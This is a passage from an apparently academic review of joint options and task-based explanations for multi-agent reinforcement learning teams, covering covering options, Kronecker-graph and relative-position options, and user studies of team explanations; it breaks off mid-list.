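Choosing well among individual options is enough only if those options can bring the team into the situations it needs. *Learning Multi-agent Skills for Tabular Reinforcement Learning using Factor Graphs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which individual covering options cannot do this. Covering options help an agent explore by linking states that are hard to reach from each other.

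To find such states, the method builds a graph with a point for every state and a line between any two states one step apart. It calculates the Laplacian matrix L = D − A, where A records which states are neighbours and D records how many neighbours each state has. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, called the Fiedler vector, gives each state a number. An agent that moves at random takes a long time to get from the states with the lowest numbers to those with the highest, so a covering option connects the two extremes. For four states in a row, the numbers are proportional to −1, −0.41, 0.41 and 1, and the option links the first state to the last.

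Suppose that one agent moves between two states, numbered 1 and 2, while another moves along a row of four, and that both move at every step. Each move changes each agent's state number by one, so the sum of the two numbers stays odd or stays even. The eight joint states therefore fall into two halves with no path between them. The second agent's covering option does not help, because going from state 1 to state 4 changes its number by three, which is also odd. A joint option that takes the team from (1, 2) to (1, 3) would connect the halves.

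The example treats an option as a new line on the graph and ignores how the team would travel along it. If neither agent could ever wait, no series of moves would lead from one half to the other, with or without options. In most tasks agents can wait, and the combinations that matter are reachable but rare, and can be very rare. In one of the researchers' mazes, eight agents have to stand in a goal area of 4 cells out of 121 at the same moment. Only (4/121)⁸ of the joint states, or about 1.4 in a trillion, earn a reward.

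### Multi-agent deep covering options

A graph of every joint state soon becomes too large to build. *Multi-agent Deep Covering Skill Discovery* (Chen, Haliem and colleagues, 2022) replaces the graph with a neural network that learns from recorded experience. The agents first explore with primitive actions, and the method then builds joint options in four stages.

**Forming sub-groups.** Each agent's policy takes the other agents' observations into account, and an attention mechanism determines how much weight each of them gets. The weight that agent i gives to agent j is

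w(i, j) = exp(kⱼ · qᵢ) / Σₙ exp(kₙ · qᵢ),

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers that the network calculates from the two agents' observations, and the sum runs over all agents except i. The weights add up to 1. The method totals them over the recorded experience and puts j in i's sub-group if j's share is at least 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. With four agents the threshold is one third, so an agent that gives the others weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 forms a pair with the first. This threshold equals the average share, and the largest share is never below average, so every agent gets at least one partner whether it needs one or not.

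**Measuring connectedness.** For each sub-group, a network learns a function f of the members' joint observation o by minimising

½ E[(f(o) − f(o′))²] + η E[(f(o)² − 1)(f(õ)² − 1) + 2 f(o) f(õ)].

In the first term, o′ is the joint observation one step after o, so the term is small if f changes little from step to step. A constant function would minimize this term but be useless. The second term prevents that by comparing o with an independently drawn joint observation õ, and it equals η[(mean of f² − 1)² + 2 · (mean of f)²]. Together, the two terms require f to vary around zero while changing slowly along the agents' paths. If a narrow gate separates two regions, f can do this by staying near +1 in one and near −1 in the other.

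The option ends when f(o) < c, where c is a chosen percentile of f over the recorded joint observations. If c is the 10th percentile, for example, the option would end in the 10% of recorded joint observations with the lowest values of f. The option may start wherever f(o) ≥ c.

**Training the option's policy.** At each step, an agent in the group receives

r + κ · [f(oₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)],

where r is its reward from the task and κ is a weight. Without discounting, the extra rewards for a whole run add up to κ times the total fall in f. The group therefore earns more for reaching poorly connected joint states, whatever route it takes.

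Finally, each agent learns its own policy over options, which chooses between primitive actions and the joint options. The rule for ending an option comes from f, so training on reward cannot shrink these options to a single step, as it tends to do in option-critic.

### The switch and the box

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a two-room world. A switch opens the gate between the rooms, and the team has 400 steps to push a box through the gate to a target. In the main version, agents 0 and 1 must touch the switch at the same time, and agents 2 and 3 must push the box in the same direction at the same time.

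The researchers compared each agent's reward during training with joint options, with individual covering options, and with no options. All three kinds of team learned to open the gate, but only the team with joint options learned to deliver the box well. Its rewards began to rise after step 5,000, when they added the options. In a version with three agents, agent 1 had to help agent 0 with the switch and then agent 2 with the box. Without joint options, agent 1 tended to get stuck once the gate was open. In an easier version, where one agent could work the switch and another could push the box alone, individual options were already useful.

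The sub-groups are the easiest part of the result to interpret. In the four-agent version, the attention weights produced the pairs {0, 1} and {2, 3}, which match the two jobs, although the method was not given the groupings. If each agent had picked one partner at random, the chance of all four picking correctly would have been 1 in 81. The three-agent version also produced the correct pairs, {0, 1} and {1, 2}, but random picks would have done so one time in four. An observer who knows the pairs can expect agent 2 to need agent 3 at the box. However, the pairs come from the attention weights, and the method has them before it learns any options.

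The task's reward also partly specified the subtasks. It included separate rewards for turning on the switch, moving the box and reaching the target, and these were part of the reward used to train the options.

### The interpretability claim and its sources

In the paper's conclusion, Jiayu Chen and colleagues write that learning with options "brings better interpretability" and could lead to explainable reinforcement learning. They measured rewards and sub-groups but report no test of explanation. The two works they cite here are by a different team, led by Ziheng Chen.

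*ReLAX* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) uses a reinforcement-learning agent to explain other models, such as one that predicts from a table of medical measurements whether a patient has diabetes. Each explanation is a counterfactual, a slightly altered input that would have led to a different prediction. At each step, the agent selects one feature, such as body mass index, and decides how much to change it. It stops when the prediction changes.

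The other work is *Explain the Explainer* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2024), which IEEE had accepted by 2022. It adds a decision tree that imitates the agent, so people can follow how the agent selects features. A small neural network at each endpoint of the tree still sets the size of the change. Using the tree caused a 5% to 11% drop in the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction.

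Neither work studies options. Every action lasts one step, and there is no initiation set or termination function. Both use the word "hierarchical" to mean splitting one decision into a feature and an amount, much as the conversational robot's network split the choice of a remark. Chen and colleagues may have cited them only as examples of explainable reinforcement learning. *Explain the Explainer* is a fair example, because its tree makes an agent's policy easier to read, but it gives no reason to think that options would do the same.

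### What an observer would have to read

Suppose that someone still wants to explain agents 2 and 3 through their joint option. Each agent observes only its own position, given by two coordinates, so the option ends when

f(x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃) < c.

These four numbers include nothing about the box or the switch, so the option ends when the two agents reach certain positions, whether or not the box is with them. The obvious name, "push the box to the target", might still work in practice if agents rarely reach those positions without the box. Researchers could check this by recording every ending and counting how often the box was at the target. The reward curves do not show this, nor how often the agents used the option or how long it lasted.

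The ending rule is also harder to draw than it was for option-critic, where one map of the maze could show where an option tended to end. If agents 2 and 3 could each stand in 100 places, there would be 10,000 combinations of positions, and showing the rule would take 100 maps for agent 2, one for each position of agent 3. Someone who could see only agent 2 would not know whether the option was about to end.

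Low values of f are supposed to mark places that the group has seldom reached together. "Go where we have rarely been" describes the option's purpose quite well, but which places count as rarely visited depends on the experience recorded before the option was built. The algorithm can also replace the joint options with a newly discovered set during training, so their names could quickly go out of date.

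The formula for f causes another stability problem. Its loss is the same for f and −f, so it doesn't determine which end of the map gets the low values. Unless the researchers fix the sign another way, a new random seed could produce the same map with the signs reversed, and the option would then lead the group in the opposite direction.

### Agents that switch at different times

Even if every option had a clear name, the team's behaviour might not divide into clear steps, because each agent chooses a new option when its current one ends, and the agents' options can end at different times. Chen and colleagues deal with this during training by updating an agent's policy over options only at the steps where that agent made a choice, but an observer has no equally simple solution.

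Consider an invented run of the easier version, with one agent at the switch and one at the box:

| Steps | Agent at the switch | Agent at the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | go to the switch | go to the box |
| 9 to 13 | stand on the switch | go to the box |
| 14 to 20 | stand on the switch | push the box to the gate |
| 21 to 25 | go to the gate | push the box to the gate |
| 26 to 30 | go to the gate | push the box to the target |

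Each agent follows three options, and its own record is easy to read. After step 1, however, the two agents never choose at the same moment, so the combined record has five rows. The gate work begins before the box moves and overlaps with that movement, so no single step divides the run into "they opened the gate, then they moved the box". If n agents each switch m times, all at different moments, the team's record has n · m + 1 rows. Four agents that switch five times each would produce 21 rows.

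Joint options solve only part of this problem. When both partners are running their group's option, they stop together, because the ending rule depends on both their positions. But each agent has its own policy over options, so one can start the joint option while the other is still using primitive actions. The record may then show agent 2 running a two-agent option without showing that agent 3 has joined. The other sub-group also follows its own timing.

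Yang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by making all players choose a skill at the same time, every ten steps. This divides the team's record clearly, but at fixed intervals regardless of when players finish their jobs. A player whose job takes 14 steps has to choose the same skill twice, and may switch to another after the first ten steps.

### Joint options that end in particular places

Jiayu Chen and colleagues also developed a kind of joint option whose endings are much easier to describe. Their method combines separate graphs, one for each agent, instead of learning a function of all the agents' observations.

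The combination is a Kronecker product. Two joint states (g, h) and (g′, h′) are neighbours in it if g and g′ are neighbours in the first agent's graph and h and h′ are neighbours in the second agent's. This matches the real joint graph exactly only if no agent affects how another can move. The researchers showed that the number for a joint state in the team's Fiedler vector is then approximately a product of one number per agent:

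F(s₁, …, sₙ) ≈ v₁(s₁) · v₂(s₂) · … · vₙ(sₙ).

Each vᵢ is an eigenvector that the method calculates from agent i's graph alone. To decide which eigenvectors to multiply, it estimates the eigenvalue of each combination as

μ = [1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)] · d₁ · d₂ · … · dₙ

and takes the combination with the second-smallest value. Here λᵢ is the eigenvalue that belongs to vᵢ in a rescaled version of agent i's Laplacian, and dᵢ is a number of neighbours from the same agent's graph. This saves a great deal of work. For four agents with 100 states each, the cost of the calculation falls from the order of 100¹² to the order of 4 × 100³.

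A product is highest or lowest when each factor is at one of its extremes, so the method can split the team's target into one place per agent, such as "agent 1 in the top-left corner and agent 2 in the bottom-right". Each agent learns a route to its own place, and the joint option ends when all the agents are in their places at once or when the team enters unexplored territory. An observer needs only one map per agent to see where everyone is going. However, the places may have no meaning in the task, and the method chooses them only because the combination is hard to reach by chance.

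These options also involve less coordination than those for the switch and the box. While an option runs, each agent moves based only on its own position, so the agents take separate routes to a shared goal. Such an option could bring two agents to opposite sides of a table, but it could not make one lift when the other does.

The agents can choose options separately or as a group. If they choose separately, each one stops when it reaches its own place, so the team's record again has no common divisions. If they choose as a group, they all start the same option at once and continue until everyone has arrived, so the team's record can be read like a single agent's. Choosing as a group also leaves fewer possibilities to learn about. With two agents, four moves and 16 joint options, there are 4² + 16 = 32 choices, compared with (4 + 16)² = 400 if the agents choose separately.

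In this case the more readable arrangement also led to faster learning. In the test mazes, all agents had to reach a goal at the same time without being told where it was. Eight agents, divided at random into pairs that shared joint options, completed the task only if each pair chose its options together. Adding more options improved the performance of these teams but worsened that of teams whose agents chose separately. In smaller teams, joint options helped even when agents chose separately. Five agents with five-agent options learned the task in about 200 episodes, while teams with individual options or none failed.

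In *Scalable Multi-agent Covering Option Discovery based on Kronecker Graphs*, Chen, Lan and colleagues (2023) extended the method to continuous movement by estimating the eigenvectors with neural networks. They also tested grids where agents could block one another, which breaks the assumption behind the product. The teams still reached the goal in 60 to 100 steps when collisions occurred in up to 63% of steps. The researchers expect larger errors where agents affect each other's movements more strongly, and note that agents have to share observations to know when a joint option may start or end.

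A list of places also leaves out the relations between the agents. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) later based its joint options on these relations.

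## Joint options built on the agents' relative positions

Kronecker-product options can send four agents to four different places, but no agent's route depends on where the others are. Steleac, Sridharan and Abel looked for joint options in which the agents' routes depend on one another's positions, in *Discovering Coordinated Joint Options via Inter-Agent Relative Dynamics* (released 31 December 2025). The ICLR 2026 version is titled *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*.

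This approach assumes that agents without a task can still learn to coordinate by making parts of their states match, much as players in a ball game adjust where they stand relative to one another. In a simple grid, the resulting options are easy to name: "form a row", "form a column" and "gather". This makes them a favourable case for explaining a team's behaviour through joint options, so any difficulties that remain probably affect other joint options too.

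### The Fermat state

The method first measures how spread out the team is. It uses the Fermat state, the state with the smallest total distance to all the agents. If sᵢ is the state of agent i and d is the distance between two states, the team's spread is

D = min Σᵢ d(sᵢ, s),

where the minimum runs over every state s that a single agent could be in. D is 0 when all agents are in the same state. Distance here means roughly the number of steps an agent would need, so two cells on either side of a long wall are far apart. A neural network learns these distances from recordings of the agents moving at random.

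Suppose three agents stand at positions 1, 2 and 9 on a line. The Fermat state is position 2, where the middle agent stands, because the total distance to the agents is smallest there, at 1 + 0 + 7 = 8. A point one step to the right would be closer to one agent but farther from the other two. The Fermat state would still be position 2 if the third agent moved to position 12.

Searching every state for the minimum takes too long in a large environment, so Steleac and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the Fermat state. However, this network minimises the average squared distance, which leads to a different answer:

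| Point | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 1 + 0 + 7 = 8 | 1 + 0 + 49 = 50 |
| 4 (the mean) | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 4 + 25 = 38 |

Squaring gives the distant agent more weight. If distances were exact step counts, a perfectly trained network would therefore output position 4, and its estimate would move to 5 if the third agent walked on to 12. This matters to someone who expects the agents to meet at the estimated point, because the agent at position 2 would stay where it is without squaring but walk to the right with it.

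### A separate distance for each feature

A single number for the spread does not show its direction. If the same three agents stand in one row of a grid, their total distance from the network's point is 10 horizontally and 0 vertically. If they stand in one column with the same gaps, it is 0 horizontally and 10 vertically. The overall spread is 10 in both cases.

The method therefore calculates a distance for each feature of an agent's state. In a plain grid, the features are the two coordinates. In Overcooked, they also include the direction a cook faces and the item it holds. Without further guidance, the network might give the same number for every feature or use only one feature. Training discourages this by adding a penalty when a feature's distance contains information about the other features beyond what that feature already provides.

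The list of distances is a compact description of the team. On a 15 by 15 grid, one agent has 225 possible positions, so four agents have 225⁴, or about 2.6 billion, joint positions if they may share cells. If distances were exact step counts, the horizontal and vertical spreads of four agents could each take only 29 values, from 0 to 28, giving 841 combinations. There are far fewer combinations because the distances leave out where the team is on the grid and which agent is where.

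### From distances to options

To turn the distances into options, Steleac and colleagues used a procedure from Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. Like the covering options of the previous section, it relies on the Laplacian matrix of the state graph, but it uses several eigenvectors at once instead of only the Fiedler vector. If e(s) is the number that an eigenvector gives to state s, an agent that moves from s to s′ receives the reward

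r = e(s′) − e(s).

The agent therefore learns to head for states with high numbers. It also has a "terminate" action, which it learns to choose once no further moves would increase its total reward. Negating an eigenvector gives another eigenvector, so each one produces two options that lead in opposite directions.

For single agents, some of these options are easy to name. Machado and colleagues found options that took the agent to the corners of an open room and others that took it down a corridor. In the four-rooms maze, the first options led to particular rooms, and only the fifth ended at a doorway.

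Steleac and colleagues applied the procedure to the list of distances instead of the agents' raw positions, which produces formations. For example, if an eigenvector equals the horizontal spread minus the vertical spread, a team that increases it spreads out sideways and removes its vertical differences until it forms a row, while a team that decreases it forms a column. If another eigenvector equals the sum of the two spreads, decreasing it gathers the agents in one spot and increasing it scatters them.

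The actual eigenvectors come from a neural network rather than such simple formulas, but the results were similar. The first eigenvector lined the agents up along one axis, and its reverse lined them up along the other. The second brought them together on both axes. These patterns appeared with both three and four agents. The researchers published pictures of four-agent teams following the first four options from several starting arrangements, with bars showing how much spread remained on each axis at the end. The bars help check whether the options' names fit, though they describe individual runs rather than averages.

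A new training run might still produce options that need different names. Every eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures how sharply its values change between neighbouring states. If two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, any weighted sum of them is also an eigenvector. In an open square grid, horizontal and vertical spread behave alike, so their separate eigenvectors share an eigenvalue and are as valid as their sum and difference. A run that produced the separate eigenvectors would yield options such as "get into one column" and "spread over many columns".

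Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) developed the method that Steleac and colleagues used to estimate eigenvectors in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*. Their proof that it settles on a single answer covers only cases without repeated eigenvalues. In their tests on 12 grids with 60 seeds each, the average similarity between the estimated and true eigenvectors was 0.84 out of 1 in a symmetrical grid and at least 0.99 in the other 11. Steleac and colleagues do not report whether their options changed when they repeated the discovery, so the instability is inferred from the mathematics and no one has measured it in these teams.

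### Starting and stopping together

At each choice, an agent picks either a joint option or a primitive action. Steleac and colleagues assume that agents running joint options can share information and that something synchronises their choices. In the experiments, the agents shared their observations directly. Picking a joint option counts as a vote for it, and the option starts only if every agent votes for it at the same step. Otherwise, the agents choose again at the next step. A running option ends when all agents choose "terminate" or after 50 steps.

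Unlike with the options for the switch and the box, a record that shows "gather" therefore means that every agent has started gathering.

The rule for ending an option has an exception. While training the policy over options, Steleac and colleagues also allowed an interruption whenever any one agent estimated that continuing was worth less than choosing again, even though starting the option had required every agent's vote. As in the landmark example of Sutton and colleagues, interruption may help the team but make the option's name a less reliable guide to where the option will end. The researchers do not report how long the options lasted or how often the team completed the formation.

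The ICLR version acknowledges that requiring all agents to agree on joint options restricts what the team can do and "may hinder their use". Two agents cannot start a joint option while the other two do another task. Agreement may also be hard to reach early in training. If four agents chose independently and at random among 20 joint options and six primitive actions, all four would pick the same joint option only about once in 23,000 steps.

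### Results in foraging and cooking

Steleac and colleagues tested their options in two games. In Level-Based Foraging, four agents collected three or five apples on a 15 by 15 grid, and the researchers set the difficulty so that all four had to work together on every apple. In Overcooked, they used the Counter Circuit kitchen and another called Forced Coordination, where a wall separates the cooks.

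They recorded 500,000 random steps in each game. From these they estimated 10 eigenvectors for Foraging, which gave 20 options, and 20 eigenvectors for Overcooked, which gave 40. They then added the options to agents that used independent Q-learning, a standard method in which each agent learns its own value estimates. They trained the teams with 10 random seeds.

In all four settings, teams with the options collected more apples or delivered more soup than the same kind of team without them. The improvement was clearest in Overcooked, where teams without them tended to get stuck in poor routines. Teams with options also outperformed the other standard methods, except in Forced Coordination, where a method that trains the agents on a shared team value did better. The options slowed learning at first, which the researchers attribute to making every option available everywhere.

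The paper reports these results as curves, without exact figures. The researchers also chose settings in which independent Q-learning was known to perform poorly, so the benefit may be smaller in other settings. Sharing information doesn't explain the gains, because the teams without options had access to the same observations.

The new options also outperformed the Kronecker-product options of Chen and colleagues and options found from the raw joint positions. In Foraging, both alternatives could make teams perform worse than they did without options. Steleac and colleagues believe this is because the first options of both kinds mostly drive agents to the edges of the grid, while collecting an apple requires all four agents to meet. By the same reasoning, Foraging suits the new method unusually well, because its options bring agents together.

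A separate analysis with 15 seeds varied the number of options. Performance in Foraging improved most with just two options, while in Overcooked it improved notably with the first ten. Someone watching a Foraging team might therefore need to learn only two options. But the researchers published pictures only of options in plain grids. They describe their choice of games as a trade-off between interpretability and variety of features, since positions on a grid are easy to draw, unlike Overcooked's mixture of positions, directions and items. Keeping the distances separate gives a richer set of options. This improved performance in Overcooked, where nobody has shown what the options look like, but made little difference in Foraging.

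### What a team label leaves out

No participant was asked to read these options, so how well people understand them is unknown. The way the options work still creates several difficulties.

The size of the joint state space limits how much a map can show. As with the switch and the box, a map for one agent is valid only while its teammates stay fixed, and in a team of four there are about 11.4 million ways to place the other three. The published maps are for teams of three, with two agents held in place by the researchers, and they show three of the 50,625 possible placements of those two.

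A single chart would partly solve this. The eigenvector depends only on the distances, so a chart with horizontal spread on one axis and vertical spread on the other would show all its values. A reader could see which formation the team is heading for, but not how each agent gets there. In Overcooked, the extra features would not fit on a two-dimensional chart.

The label also doesn't identify which agent does what, because the construction adds up distances, and the total stays the same when two identical agents swap places. Suppose the agents at positions 1, 2 and 9 start to gather. They could meet at 2, with the agent at 9 doing almost all the walking, or at 5, which every agent can reach within four steps. "Gather" is accurate in both cases, but an observer can't tell from it whether the agent at position 2 is about to move. An observer also can't tell whether the team will gather near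 an apple, because the distances leave out anything that isn't specific to an agent.

Labels become less precise when the agents differ. Steleac and colleagues tried a team of three in which one agent's state had only one coordinate. One option made all three agents match on that coordinate and the other two also match on their second coordinate. An accurate label would have to describe the agents separately, which a team label was supposed to avoid.

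Another difficulty is that one agent's behaviour can depend on what the others observe. The policy inside a joint option uses the team's shared history, so an agent in the same cell with the same things in view may go left in one run and right in another because a teammate on the far side of the grid has moved. An observer who can see only that agent cannot anticipate the change.

The published maps illustrate this dependence. When the researchers moved the two fixed teammates, the maps for the new options changed, while those for the Kronecker-product options stayed the same. The researchers wanted the new options to respond this way so that agents could adapt to one another. But this means that one map per agent, which is enough for Kronecker-product options, is not enough for the new ones. Closer coordination seems likely to make individual agents harder to understand on their own in general,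 though no study has tested this on people.

### One label or four

Separate records for each agent may be even harder to follow than a team label. If four agents have eight individual options each, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations at any moment. An observer would have to work out from four labels that the team is gathering, and check again whenever one of them changed. A joint record would contain the single label "gather". Identifying one of 20 joint options takes about 4.3 bits of information, compared with 12 bits for one of 4,096 combinations.

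These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of joint options. A reader of the separate records has to learn only eight names, not 4,096, and can often guess what a combination means. The 20 joint options also cover far fewer kinds of behaviour. When none suits the situation, the agents fall back on primitive actions, and the joint record contains nothing useful. Still, the team label is probably enough for a person who wants to know whether the team is about to meet, though someone standing in agent 3's way needs information about that agent.

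An experiment with large groups of simulated drones offers indirect support for team labels. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), people supervised four groups of 200 drones. Each group searched part of a city and had to settle on the best target. One display showed every drone, while the other showed only the groups, with shading for how many members were undecided, favoured a target, had committed to one or were moving to it.

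People with the group display answered 89.9% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 65.3% for people who saw every drone. They also did better on questions about what would happen next, such as whether support for a target would fall (89.9% against 65.5%). They decided faster and picked the best target more often, although they found the task more mentally demanding.

The comparison was not randomised. The 28 people who used each display came from different universities, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The example questions concern groups and targets, which suits a group display. Also, 800 moving dots are much harder to follow than four agents. Earlier studies conflict. In one that Roundtree and colleagues cite, people did worse with an abstract display when they had to guide a swarm to some places and away from others. Finally, unlike learned joint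 options, the drones' states had names from the start.

Researchers could test these arguments directly by showing people a team of four agents running joint options and giving them the team label, a description of each agent's movement, or neither. They could then ask about the team, such as whether all four agents will be in the same row ten steps later, and about one agent, such as which way agent 3 will move next. If the arguments are right, the team label will help much more with questions about the team than with questions about one agent.

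## Explaining teams by the order of their tasks

Researchers have not yet tested joint options on people, but they have tested other team explanations built from units longer than one action. The most developed work began with *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022). It describes a team by the tasks it completes, such as rescuing a victim, and by who completes them and in what order.

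### A chart of the most likely plan

In the main example, a drone and two ground robots search a small grid. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing an obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can put out the fire.

The method reduces each moment of the trained team's behaviour to yes-or-no facts that the user has chosen, such as whether the drone has detected the victim. It then counts how often one combination of facts leads to another. This gives a network of 63 states and 577 transitions, which is too complicated to read, so the method picks out the most probable route to completing every task. It gives each transition with probability p a length of −log p. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is also the most probable. A chart then shows only the completed tasks:

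| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot 1 | | obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | victim | obstacle | |
| Drone | victim | | fire |

The most probable route may be uncommon. This one has seven transitions. If each had a probability of 0.8, the team would take exactly that route in 21% of runs, though other routes could produce the same chart.

Boggess and colleagues showed 116 people such charts and animations of the team's most likely behaviour. On average, people answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. This suggests that tasks can be a better unit of explanation than movements for some purposes. But one question was which robots are needed to remove the obstacle, and people could read the answer almost directly from the chart.

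### Answering questions about a team

The same paper tested written answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The method separates the states in which the drone rescues the victim from those in which it doesn't, then finds a short logical condition that distinguishes them. An unfiltered version produced conditions about irrelevant facts, such as whether a ground robot had noticed the fire. The filtered version considers only the robots and facts that matter for the task. People answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered version and 2.3 with the unfiltered one. Some of this improvement came from the designers, who had built into the filter the fact that a rescue takes two robots.

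*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) presents a method for explaining why a team would not follow a user's plan. Suppose the user wants robots 1 and 2 to remove the obstacle, then robot 1 to rescue the victim, then robots 2 and 3 to fight the fire. The method looks for a run that follows this plan. If it finds none, it explains the first step that fails, corrects that step and checks the plan again. In this example, it reports that the robots have to fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot 1 needs robot 3's help to rescue the victim.

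The 88 participants used these explanations to judge whether other plans would work. On average, they got 3.1 of 4 questions right, compared with 0.6 when they read baseline explanations, which covered only the first failure. Choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" would score higher than 0.6, so the baseline probably misled people. In the published example, the baseline left out robot 1's need for help, so nobody could have worked out the right answer from it. The study is therefore better evidence that incomplete explanations mislead people than that tasks are a good unit of explanation.

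### From recordings to a diagram

The 2022 charts put every task in a single sequence. Such a sequence is harder to construct when each agent acts on its own observations without a shared clock. Each agent's record may be clear even though the team's record has no common steps, as with the agents at the switch and the box. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, solved this with a partial order, in which only some pairs of tasks have a known order. Saulières notes that landmark summaries of single agents are also partial orders.

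The method builds a diagram from one run:

1. It reduces each agent's recording to the list of tasks the agent completed, which it infers from rewards and changes of state.
2. It goes through the lists one agent at a time. A task that is new to the diagram gets a box with the agent's name. If the task already has a box, the method adds the agent's name to it.
3. It draws an arrow to each task from the task the same agent completed before it, or from the start if there was none.
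4. It deletes every arrow that the other arrows make redundant.

Suppose three robots complete four tasks:

| Robot | Tasks in the order it completed them |
|---|---|
| 1 | fire, obstacle, victim |
| 2 | fire, stairs, victim |
| 3 | obstacle |

Robot 1's list produces the chain start → fire → obstacle → victim. Robot 2's list adds its name to the fire and the victim, and adds a new branch, fire → stairs → victim. Robot 3's list adds its name to the obstacle and an arrow from the start to the obstacle. Step 4 deletes this arrow, because the obstacle already comes after the fire. The finished diagram has five arrows:

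- start → fire (robots 1 and 2)
- fire → obstacle (robots 1 and 3)
- fire → stairs (robot 2)
- obstacle → victim (robots 1 and 2)
- stairs → victim (robots 1 and 2)

A reader can see who worked together and that the rescue came last. It is uncertain whether the team cleared the obstacle before or after robot 2 checked the stairs, because no robot did both tasks and no chain of arrows connects them.

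Boggess and colleagues proved that, for a given run, no path through the diagram contradicts the order of any agent's tasks, and every agent's full task list appears along some path. The paper describes an arrow as meaning that one task "must precede" another, but a single run shows only that one came before the other. Robot 2 may have had to put out the fire to reach the stairs, or it may just have come to the fire first.

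The diagram also leaves out unfinished work. If robot 3 spent 40 steps trying to reach the victim and gave up, the diagram would not show it.

### Answers that say "may"

The method answers questions by combining diagrams from many runs and separating what is certain from what is uncertain. Using only the diagram above, the answer to "What do the robots do after checking the stairs?" would be that they rescue the victim next and may also remove the obstacle. The answer to "When do robots 1 and 3 remove the obstacle?" would be that the fire must be out and that the stairs may need to be checked. Here, "may" means only that the order is unknown, not that there is any reason to think the stairs matter.

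Such answers can become useless in large teams. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

The diagrams are small partly because each covers a single run. For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, each diagram had eight boxes, including the start, while the baseline summary had 534. But the baseline covered 100 runs, and 100 diagrams would contain 800 boxes. All 100 diagrams were different, so no single one could represent the team's usual behaviour, although the number of arrows took only six different values.

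### What people did with the explanations

In the first of two user studies, 20 people used each kind of summary to answer six questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans, each as a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules taken from the diagram. The baseline showed a separate flowchart for each robot, with its most likely sequence highlighted. On average, people answered 4.25 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01).

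The flowcharts made teamwork hard to see, since people had to compare them to find out which robots worked together. They could also mislead, because a robot's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely plan.

In the second study, 21 people answered "when", "why not" and "what" questions about four robots with four tasks. The baseline explained each robot separately, merged the results and left out uncertain conditions. People did significantly better with the new explanations on all three kinds of question (p ≤ 0.01 for each). But in the published "what" example, people had to select every task that *could* come next. The new explanation listed those tasks, while the baseline listed only the ones certain to come next, so part of the advantage again comes from having the information needed to answer.

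In all these studies, participants also rated seven qualities of the explanations, such as satisfaction, completeness and trust:

| Explanation | People | Correct answers, new | Correct answers, baseline | Ratings significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2022 | 116 | 1.8 of 2 | 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Answers, 2022 | 116 | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Answers about plans, 2023 | 88 | 3.1 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
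| Summaries, 2026 | 20 | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Answers, 2026 | 21 | shown only as a chart | shown only as a chart | 7 of 7 |

Every difference in correct answers was statistically significant. Each person gave several answers, and the 2022 tests seem to have treated them as independent, but the differences are probably too large for this to change the conclusion.

Ratings improved less than performance, most clearly for the summaries. Both times, only completeness was rated significantly higher, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.04. Neither p-value would meet the stricter threshold that Fernandes and Sardinha applied because they tested many ratings at once. The gap between ratings and performance appeared in the 2026 summary study even though participants gave their ratings after learning how many questions they had answered correctly. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people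 may have liked the familiar look of the flowcharts.

Ratings can miss an important fault. In the 2023 study, the baseline left out failures that people needed to know about, but they did not rate it as significantly less complete because they had no way of knowing how many failures there were.

### Tasks are not joint options

These studies show that people can use descriptions of a team in units longer than one action. They provide less evidence about whether longer units are better, because both summaries in the 2026 study used tasks. Only the 2022 study compared tasks with visible movement, which it showed in animations.

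Designers defined and named the tasks, and the researchers produced the descriptions after training, from agents with ordinary policies, so the descriptions are not evidence about learned joint options. No agent chose "rescue the victim" as a unit and committed to it. A completed task is also easy to confirm, because the victim has either been rescued or not, whereas a joint option such as "gather" is only something the team attempts.

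A description made after training can still be checked against what agents do. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) summarised the behaviour of four tanks in the video game *StarCraft II* by keeping only actions that at least two tanks took in the same interval. The resulting script was to move away from the enemy, spread out, advance, then attack one enemy at a time. Tanks that followed the script won 93.2% of their games, compared with 93.7% for the trained team. Without the spreading moves, they won only 19.8%.

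The script therefore captured what the team needed to do to win, at least in a scenario with little randomness. It doesn't show that the trained agents made decisions in those units. The 31 participants in the user study gave the explanations good ratings, but Wai and colleagues did not ask them to predict anything.

### How to test joint options

Researchers could adapt Boggess and colleagues' studies to joint options. Level-Based Foraging would be a convenient game because Boggess and colleagues have already explained teams that play it, and *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* presents joint options for it.

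1. Researchers train a team with joint options, and one group of people names them, as in the test suggested for single agents.
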